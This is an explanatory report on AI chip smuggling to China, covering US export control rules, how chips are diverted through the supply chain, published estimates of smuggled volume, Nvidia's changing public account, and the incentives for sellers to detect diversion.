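# Who should detect AI chip smuggling: government, industry, and when regulators should step in

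## What is AI chip smuggling, and who is legally bound to prevent it?

AI chip smuggling means deliberately moving advanced AI chips to users or countries for which the United States has not authorised their export. AI chips are processors built to train and run large AI models. The best known are the H100, H200 and Blackwell series from Nvidia, which dominates the market. Officials also use a broader term, "diversion", which covers any case where a controlled chip reaches an unauthorised user or country, whether or not anyone intended it.

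The US has restricted AI chip exports since October 2022, but chips still get through. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a survey of recent enforcement by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Operation Gatekeeper, a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025 against a network that had allegedly shipped, or tried to ship, at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Nobody has a firm count of the total, partly because sellers and the government each have only some of the means to find missing chips. Sellers know who ordered the chips, who paid and where they were shipped, but treat that information as a trade secret. The government can subpoena, fine and imprison, but it has few inspectors.

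Three federal agencies enforce US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, and decides who gets a licence. It also investigates breaches, imposes civil penalties and carries out end-use checks, in which officials visit sites to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. The Justice Department prosecutes people and companies that wilfully break the rules, and can seek the extradition of suspects. US Customs and Border Protection polices the ports, where it can hold cargo, and sees the electronic filings that exporters make before goods leave the country.

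### What the rules cover

From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send AI chips above set performance levels to China. In November 2023 BIS added a test based on the buyer's ownership. Exporters now also need a licence to sell these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the buyer is located, so it covers a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore.

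Some exporters began to doubt the ownership test after May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that had incorporated the test a few months earlier. BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test still applied. Detecting diversion therefore requires finding out who owns the buyer, because an address alone does not settle whether a sale is lawful.

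In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its rules on selling advanced AI chips to China. It had presumed that it would refuse any application, but it now judges applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case, on terms set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Its memory bandwidth must also be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The applicant must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, that it will ship no more than half as much to China and Macau as to customers in the US, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each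 shipment before it leaves.

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is far above the threshold, so the presumption of refusal still applies to it. The relaxation also covers only direct exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will refuse the licence.

Trade under this policy began slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that exports of H200s to China had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries under China's own import licences came in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that by November Nvidia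 had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in a single quarter and had then stopped shipping them. Approvals far exceeded the deliveries Kessler had described. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

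A lawful trade of this size makes smuggling harder to detect. Before 2026, finding an H200 in a Beijing data centre was close to proof of a violation. Now whoever finds one has to match its serial number to a licence, and the seller and BIS hold the records needed to do that.

The rules tightened again on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, five countries where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

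The same rule reaches computing power that Chinese companies rent. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in a third country could therefore lawfully serve customers who could not lawfully have been sent the chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 TPP each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this limit applies across linked sites as well as to a single building. An operator that crosses the limit after the chips arrive also needs a licence, so a violation can now happen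 without any chips being moved. Renting computing power is not smuggling, but it gives a Chinese developer much the same benefit, and a seller who wants to stay within the law has to ask about both.

### Why the United States limits computing power

BIS has given military reasons for the controls from the start. It says the Chinese armed forces use advanced chips to speed up planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The November 2026 rule extends the argument to AI models, on the grounds that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage or disinformation, no matter who owns the data center.

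Quantity matters because a handful of servers would do little for a military programme, but several thousand can train a capable model. BIS has therefore told sellers to look more closely at data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, enough for several thousand H100s. A detection system can miss small consignments and still serve its purpose, as long as it catches the large ones and the small ones do not add up to a large quantity.

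The US government has been inconsistent about which chip exports are dangerous. BIS cited national security to justify both its old presumption of denial and the January 2026 relaxation, in the second case pointing to the benefits of American leadership in AI. The relaxation makes enforcement more important, because allowing some chips to go to named buyers on stated conditions is only effective to the extent that someone can check whether those conditions are met.

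### From Nvidia to the data centre

A rack-mounted server with eight Nvidia chips can pass through several companies before it reaches its user. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which builds the machine and sells it to a distributor, a wholesaler that seldom deals with end customers. The distributor sells it to a reseller, which sells it to the company that will run it in a data centre. Many sales skip some of these steps, and large customers may buy directly from Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that there are only a few big distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but a great many small resellers worldwide.

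Smugglers can divert chips at almost any point in the supply chain. Some diversion starts inside the United States, with a buyer who claims to be purchasing for an American customer. In Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors say, straw purchasers had chips sent to American warehouses, where workers replaced the maker's labels with those of an invented brand and described the goods as adapters in the export papers. A server maker or reseller that sells to such a buyer is making a domestic sale, so it doesn't need an export licence and may notice nothing suspicious except the customer.

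Other schemes hide the chips' destination with paperwork that can be complete but false. Prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Florida front company, used fake contracts to make it look as if its chips were going to users in Malaysia and Thailand. ALX Solutions, a California company, allegedly sent its shipments through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and named the forwarders as the final recipients.

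Chips can also be diverted after an apparently proper delivery, when a data centre operator resells its servers or moves them elsewhere. A later inspection may not reveal that the servers are gone. In a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Supermicro, prosecutors allege that the conspirators put non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China.

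Each of these schemes leaves evidence in records held by different organizations. Avellar and Grunewald list the documents that a full trace would need. The table shows which companies would normally hold them and what a US agency receives without asking.

| Step | Who holds the records | What the records contain | What a US agency receives unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to server maker | Nvidia | Contract, quantity, chip serial numbers, direct buyer | No export filing if the sale is domestic |
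| Server maker to distributor | Server maker | Purchase order, invoice, server serial numbers | An export filing, if the server leaves from the US |
| Shipment | Exporter, freight forwarder, carrier | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | The same export filing, with the declared recipient and destination |
| Distributor to reseller to end user | Distributor and reseller | Invoices, end-use statement, name of the next buyer | Usually nothing, once the goods are abroad |
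| Installation | Data centre operator | Receiving log, rack map, inventory by serial number | Nothing, unless a licence or special status requires reports |

The seller therefore has only some of the records. Nvidia knows its customers well, and it may know the final user of a large project because its engineers help build it. But the name that would expose a diversion is often in the records of a small reseller in another country, and that reseller may be the smuggler. Nvidia must rely on contracts to see those records, and BIS must rely on the cooperation of a foreign government.

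The filing system also has a geographical gap, because exporters file declarations only for goods that leave the United States. They file none for a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, and server makers assemble many machines there or elsewhere outside the US. The foreign direct product rule still brings this hardware under US law by extending the EAR to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. The November 2026 rule closes part of the filing gap, because a sale to Malaysia now needs a licence unless the buyer is American, and BIS learns who the buyer is from the application before the server moves.

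### What a seller has to know and ask

A seller's duties under the EAR depend heavily on what it knows. The regulations define knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a "high probability" that something is so or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard of facts or its wilful avoidance of them. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a "reasonable person" standard, under which knowledge would have included what a sensible exporter ought to have realised, but the current definition keeps the old wording. BIS therefore has to show that the seller itself had such knowledge, and proof of carelessness may not be enough.

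The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how a company should act under this standard. The seller first decides whether a transaction shows any red flags, meaning signs of possible diversion, such as a customer whose business has no use for the product. If it finds one, it must inquire before shipping, and if the answers do not resolve its concerns, it should hold the sale or take the matter to BIS. It must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from saying where the goods are going. If there are no red flags, the seller may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it unless another rule requires it.

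The list of red flags is therefore important, because it largely determines when a seller must start asking questions. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security in May 2025, added eleven flags specific to AI chips. Several concern the customer's identity: a home address with an order too large for personal use, a company with almost no presence online, or a refusal to say where the parent company is headquartered. Others concern the delivery, such as a freight forwarder or a virtual office where a data centre should be. The flags also include a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the servers, and a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

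The flags vary in usefulness. Power and cooling make a good test, because a shell company would find it hard to fake a substation. Less usefully, BIS also flags any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and any customer whose purchases rose sharply afterwards. ALX Solutions would have failed the first test, since its founders set it up 20 days after the licence requirement began. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a worldwide rush for AI chips followed, so a large share of honest buyers would fail as well. A seller that took both flags literally would have to investigate much of its customer list, but if it got used to dismissing them, they would no longer help it detect smuggling.

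BIS also recommends know-your-customer checks on who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. It advises sellers to check when the buyer was incorporated, collect a signed end-user certificate, and get a written statement from the data centre that it can run the equipment. It lists site visits and independent third-party audits only as "best practice". A company can skip a recommended step without breaking the law. The guidance matters legally mainly because a company that ignored a published warning sign will struggle to persuade an investigator that it did not see the risk.

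The duty to investigate is stricter for licensed sales, which the government already knows about. A company that sells H200s to China under the January 2026 policy has to describe the buyer's customer checks and physical security in its application, and list remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

### Who pays when a chip goes astray

A company can be strictly liable for its own exports, which means BIS can impose a civil penalty for shipping a chip without a required licence even if the cause was an honest mistake, such as a clerk's misclassification. A federal appeals court accepted strict liability for export penalties in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a case under an earlier statute. For criminal liability, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which in practice means showing that a person knew the conduct was unlawful and did it anyway.

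A seller's liability usually ends at resale. Suppose a server maker lawfully sells a hundred machines to a distributor in Thailand, and the distributor's customer sends them to Shenzhen. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server maker are liable only if they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. The reseller breaks American law, because the EAR apply to the goods wherever they go, and BIS can fine it or put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to which exporters may not sell controlled goods without a licence. It is harder to collect the fine from a shell company abroad or to arrest its director.

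The manufacturer, which has the most money and the best information, therefore bears little legal risk for what happens two sales later, while the risk falls on firms that can disappear. This is defensible, because a manufacturer does not control what strangers do with its products, and it would be harsh to punish Nvidia for a lie told to another company's customer. But a seller has no legal reason to trace a chip after a lawful sale, and some reason not to, since what it learns may count as knowledge when the same customer orders again. The ban on self-blinding is meant to stop sellers from avoiding such knowledge, but it works only if someone can later prove that the seller did so deliberately.

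The law allows heavy penalties. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, sets a criminal fine of up to $1 million for each violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The civil maximum for each violation is either a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute set the fixed sum at $300,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $374,000 by 2025. For AI chips, the limit based on transaction value matters more, since a diverted shipment worth $50 million exposes the exporter to a civil penalty of up to $100 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which a firm that depends on foreign sales may fear more than the fine. Morrison Foerster lists probation, yearly compliance reports and internal audits as other penalties for companies.

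### What the state can see, and what stays secret

Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file Electronic Export Information, which declares the goods, their quantity and their recipient. BIS, customs and the Census Bureau can all read these filings. Exporters must also keep their transaction records for five years. However, the ordinary record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs, as Avellar and Grunewald note, so a data centre that holds thousands of controlled chips generally need not keep a list that officials could check against the racks. BIS does require such logs, with reports twice a year, from data centres that have a special pre-approved status. For the rest, it must rely on licence applications and export filings, which show total exports over the years but not which chips a data centre holds now.

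BIS can demand much more information than it routinely receives. It can order a company to preserve documents, issue administrative subpoenas, ask to interview staff and in some cases copy entire devices. It may also review the invoices and shipping papers behind an export even when no violation has come to light, although Avellar and Grunewald find it unclear how systematically it does so. A company cannot refuse a subpoena simply because its customer list is a trade secret. In practice, BIS is limited by the need to know which company to ask and what to ask for, and by the need for staff to review the response.

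People outside the government see far less, because export filings are closed to the public for commercial and security reasons. The Export Control Reform Act shields licence applications from disclosure unless the Commerce Department decides that publication is in the national interest, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to leak confidential business information. Researchers and journalists therefore have to reconstruct the trade from court papers, foreign customs data and leaks. In a rare exception, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast used powers in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licence figures in November 2026. Those figures cover applications to sell to China, so they do not capture smuggling, which takes place without a licence application.

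A seller that refuses an order because it suspects the customer usually has no duty to tell BIS. The regulations encourage companies to disclose their own violations by offering more lenient treatment, but refusing a sale is not a violation. The customer can then try another reseller, who may not know about the refusal.

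## How many chips are smuggled, and how would anyone know?

Nobody can count smuggled AI chips directly, because no seller or agency has a full record of where AI chips end up. The published totals are estimates, and most start from cases that prosecutors or journalists have already found.

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and AI progress. It found that smugglers had probably moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than two.

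The same report implies that China bought legally or made for itself about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the low end of that range, smuggling supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power, at the median about a third, and at the high end more than half.

These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

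### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from the supply side and from the market inside China, and then combined the results. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer, so the two estimates should match.

For the supply side, the group listed the alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025 that it found in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These totaled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90 percent of the H100-equivalents come from two cases. The case against people affiliated with Supermicro accounts for about 141,000, and about 111,000 seemed to be missing from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies smuggling.

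The group then discounted the list, because most of the allegations are unproven. It assumed the reports are about 80 percent accurate, that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Finally, it divided the total by a detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light, with a median of 25 percent. It repeated the calculation many times with random values for these inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The median result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

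A rough hand calculation uses the midpoint of each range. Supermicro accounts for about 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed for 56,000 and all the other cases for about 30,000. The accuracy discount reduces the sum to roughly 150,000, and dividing that by 0.25 gives 600,000.

Dividing by 0.25 also multiplies every error in the list by four. The Megaspeed entry has become less certain since the estimate came out in April 2026, because Nvidia, as Grunewald notes, later said it had identified "substantially" all of that company's chips. Removing Megaspeed lowers the hand calculation by nearly 180,000.

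Epoch AI estimated the market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. Sales per seller are much less certain, at 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US government had restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and one reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware. It also raised the total, assuming that about 18 percent of chips bypass these sellers. This gave a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

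The group combined the two estimates by averaging the simulated results, giving the supply side more weight. Averaging narrows the range and, with distributions as lopsided as these, raises the median. The narrower range is not fully justified, because the two estimates rest partly on the same evidence. Several smugglers from the press investigations appear in both lists.

### What the detection rate does to the total

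If the known cases involve N chips, and those are a fraction *d* of all smuggled chips, the total is N divided by *d*. The last column of the table uses the 150,000 from the hand calculation.

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled | Undetected chips for each detected one | Total if N is 150,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10N | 9 | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 4N | 3 | 600,000 |
| 40% | 2.5N | 1.5 | 375,000 |
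| 80% | 1.25N | 0.25 | 187,500 |

The first and last rows come close to the ends of the supply-side range, 1.6 million and 180,000, so most of the spread comes from this one assumption. There is little evidence for it. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expected a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for AI chips. Epoch AI's report gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note.

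The detection rate is also a poor measure of how well the government is doing, because it includes cases that journalists find. The Megaspeed entry, for example, came from press reporting.

Counting prosecutions has the same problem. Suppose the cases brought in one year cover 50,000 chips, and those brought the next year cover 100,000. Investigators may have doubled their detection rate from 25 to 50 percent while smuggling stayed at 200,000 chips. Or smuggling may have doubled to 400,000 chips while the detection rate stayed at 25 percent. Smuggling may even have risen to a million chips while the rate fell to 10 percent. Enforcement improved in the first case and worsened in the last, but the court records would show the same number of chips. A year with no prosecutions could likewise mean that there was no smuggling or that nobody investigated it.

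### The CNAS estimate of 2025

Epoch AI took much of its method for the Chinese market from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They published in June 2025, before Operation Gatekeeper and the Supermicro indictment, so they relied mainly on press reports and online advertisements.

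They modelled two routes. In the first, many small sellers buy through shell companies. Based on a Wall Street Journal count of about 70 sellers, 25 of them verified, they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips a year each, or 120,000 chips in total. In the second route, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts. Each buys 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sends 40 to 99 percent of them to China.

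Grunewald and Fist estimated only a 20 percent chance that the second route was in use in 2024. Later allegations suggest that this kind of scheme deserved more weight, at least by 2025. Epoch AI treats the two largest cases on its list as evidence of diversion by cloud companies.

The main difference between the methods is that CNAS used no detection rate. It built its total from guesses about how smugglers operate, while Epoch AI also worked up from named cases. The CNAS model avoids dividing by an unknown detection rate, but it depends heavily on how much a typical seller sells, which is also unknown. CNAS also conceded that it had focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and had probably underestimated the difficulties.

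Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS figures to 2025. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Period | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025), chips | The same, in H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
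| Both years | 378,000 | 452,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers had switched to newer chips. The estimates roughly agree, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI reused the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales.

### Evidence that does not depend on known cases

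Customs records offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would plausibly appear in Chinese records because selling them is legal in China, so importers have less reason to lie. But trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips.

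Advertisements are easier to find but less reliable. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Among the listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be roughly 100,000 chips. They warned that some listings were probably fake and that the largest deals would never appear on such sites.

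Shipment-level records show far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, well under 1 percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its count would miss servers that smugglers relabeled as something else.

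Some newer claims are much higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, possibly as many as 1.5 million chips, had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. Grunewald recounts a report in The Information, which cited two people, that a former Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips. Some of those chips may belong to cases already on Epoch AI's list. But if most are new, this one allegation involves more chips than the whole list did in April 2026, and the detection rate at that time was low.

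Researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The traces are better evidence that Chinese developers used the chips than that anyone smuggled them, because a developer could have rented them in Malaysia.

### Nvidia's changing account

For a long time Nvidia disputed that its chips were being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily and that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). In the interview, which Fortune also carried, he said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons.

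This argument was weak even then. The two-ton system is a rack with 72 AI chips, while the sellers that CNAS found were offering ordinary servers and single cards. Weight also doesn't stop a smuggler from shipping machines as normal freight with false papers. Singapore had already charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

Huang's claim would have been easier to defend if he had said that nobody had published proof tracing particular chips. Grunewald and Fist accepted that such proof, with serial numbers and the names of those involved, was scarce. But they argued that the lack of proof did not mean there was no smuggling, because companies had little incentive to look for it, BIS had few people to investigate, and outside researchers could not see the sales records.

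Nvidia later called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible as a share of the world's AI chips, because Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of global computing power. But the export controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and the same estimate is about a third of China's total.

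By the spring of 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was publicly urging Supermicro to tighten its export compliance, Techstrong IT (2026) reported. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

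Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls but acknowledged that it needed to do more about national security (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, wording that closely follows the legal knowledge standard.

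In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). When she pressed him on his earlier statements, Huang replied, "It was not a lie," Mollman reported. He said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

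### Which records would narrow the range

A random check would help most, because it doesn't require assuming what share of smuggling gets detected. Suppose inspectors picked 1,000 exported chips at random from a list of serial numbers and tried to find each one. If 50 were missing, the true share of missing chips would probably be between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, and multiplying that range by total exports would give an estimate of how many chips were missing. Inspecting only suspicious customers can't produce such an estimate, because it leaves out chips sold to everyone else. Inspectors would also have to switch the machines on, because smugglers have allegedly left replicas behind. A missing chip is not necessarily in China.

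Nvidia holds the serial numbers for the first step. Huang told senators that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence, software to help find its chips, so it may also have some of the locations. Server makers and data centre operators hold the rest, so no single organisation has the whole list.

Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule that would require the owner of controlled chips to tell BIS whenever more than 100 of the chips changed location or owner within three months, if a foreign place or company was involved. The owner would have to give every chip's serial number. Smugglers would not report honestly, but officials would at least know where each chip was supposed to be.

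BIS could narrow the range sooner by publishing how many chips its end-use checks cover, how many of those are missing, and how many chips are under investigation. Epoch AI had to guess at investigations that were still secret. Publishing these figures would improve the estimate of N, but the detection rate would stay unknown unless BIS chose some of its checks at random.

Brokers and buyers in China have the best records of which chips arrived. Researchers who traced American chips in Russian weapons used hardware that Ukrainian soldiers collected from the battlefield, but Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has a similar reason to help. American intelligence agencies may know more than they publish. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's total computing power.

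## Why let the companies lead, and what do they gain or lose by looking?

Outside China, the sellers have the best records for tracing a smuggled chip, and they can search those records quickly. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre, identifying the chips by serial numbers listed in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker that built the system, said it had matched the numbers to a late 2025 sale to a customer in Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte said no American official or Taiwanese investigator had yet contacted it.

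Under industry-led detection, companies would use this kind of access before a journalist asks questions. The arguments for this are good, but a company may lose a sale by looking hard and may have nothing to lose if it doesn't look.

### What sellers can see and do

Nvidia and the server makers know who placed each order, and they keep some contact with the hardware after delivery. A customer who wants a repair normally has to give a serial number, and Nvidia's servers can log where drivers and other software are downloaded. But these records are incomplete, and they will catch careless buyers more often than professional smugglers. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from banned hardware, so a smuggler's customer doesn't have to send a broken card back to Nvidia. One person can also download software for a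 thousand machines.

Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2025 suggest that it knew where its chips were first delivered but had no commercial reason to follow them further. Some critics doubt that it knew even that much. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, notes that Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of revenue, to customers billed in Singapore, while shipments there accounted for less than 2 percent. He concludes that Nvidia built a business that never needed to know where its chips ended up. But Nvidia could not have reported the shipment figure without some record of where it shipped.

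Sellers can also act faster than officials. A seller can turn down an order in a day, without proof, because the buyer's answers are vague. It can write inspection rights into its contracts and use them in Malaysia or Thailand, where US officials need the host government's cooperation. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how American regulators in several fields already require large firms to reserve such rights and to punish business partners who break the rules. He considers this promising for regulators who are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed system creates "unaccountable authority". For instance, an honest start-up in Kuala Lumpur that Nvidia refuses to supply has nobody to appeal to.

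Lawyers call a firm in this position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly profit from it, but could prevent it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. This kind of liability makes most sense when the main wrongdoer is out of reach and the gatekeeper can stop the wrong at little expense. AI chips fit quite well, because the smuggler may be a shell company abroad and every Nvidia chip starts with one company. But the theory supports industry-led detection only where the law penalises gatekeepers for failing to prevent the wrong.

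Nvidia says it already screens for smuggling. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that a global team evaluates potential sales, checks buyers and looks for red flags. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence to new posts, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang also said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and offered to share information with the government. These are real commitments of staff and authority, but most are new, and nobody outside the company can yet judge the results. The rest of the industry is also willing in principle. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) says its members are "fully committed" to complying with export controls, although it opposes a legal requirement to build tracking into chips.

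Avellar and Grunewald also favour checks by private companies alongside BIS, because BIS has too few people and outdated technology. One such check uses software to search corporate filings for a buyer's hidden links to companies on the Entity List. It works before a sale and costs the government little, but it can't show what happens to the chips afterwards.

Gigabyte fits that pattern. It required written assurances that its customers would not divert servers, and it believed it had made further, smaller shipments to the same Malaysian customer after the one Bloomberg traced. At any point in 2026, it could have asked that customer to show that the first system was still there.

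### When refusing an order pays

Suppose a seller receives an order that looks suspicious. Let *m* be the profit it loses by refusing, *p* the chance that the authorities catch and penalise it if it ships, and *F* the penalty. The expected penalty is *p* times *F*, so a seller that cares only about money will refuse when

*pF* > *m*.

A seller that earns a 70 percent margin on a $100 million order would give up $70 million by refusing it. The maximum civil fine is generally twice the value of the transaction, here $200 million. If the chance of a penalty is 10 percent, the expected fine is $20 million, so shipping leaves the seller an expected $50 million ahead.

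These numbers are illustrative but plausible. Grunewald and Fist cite a report that one smuggler handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Gross margin is the right measure here because Nvidia has already paid to design the chip, whether or not it makes the sale. The least certain number is *p*. Grunewald and Fist say that China's long history of smuggling American technology has "rarely resulted in criminal or civil penalties", so 10 percent may well be too high for a large company.

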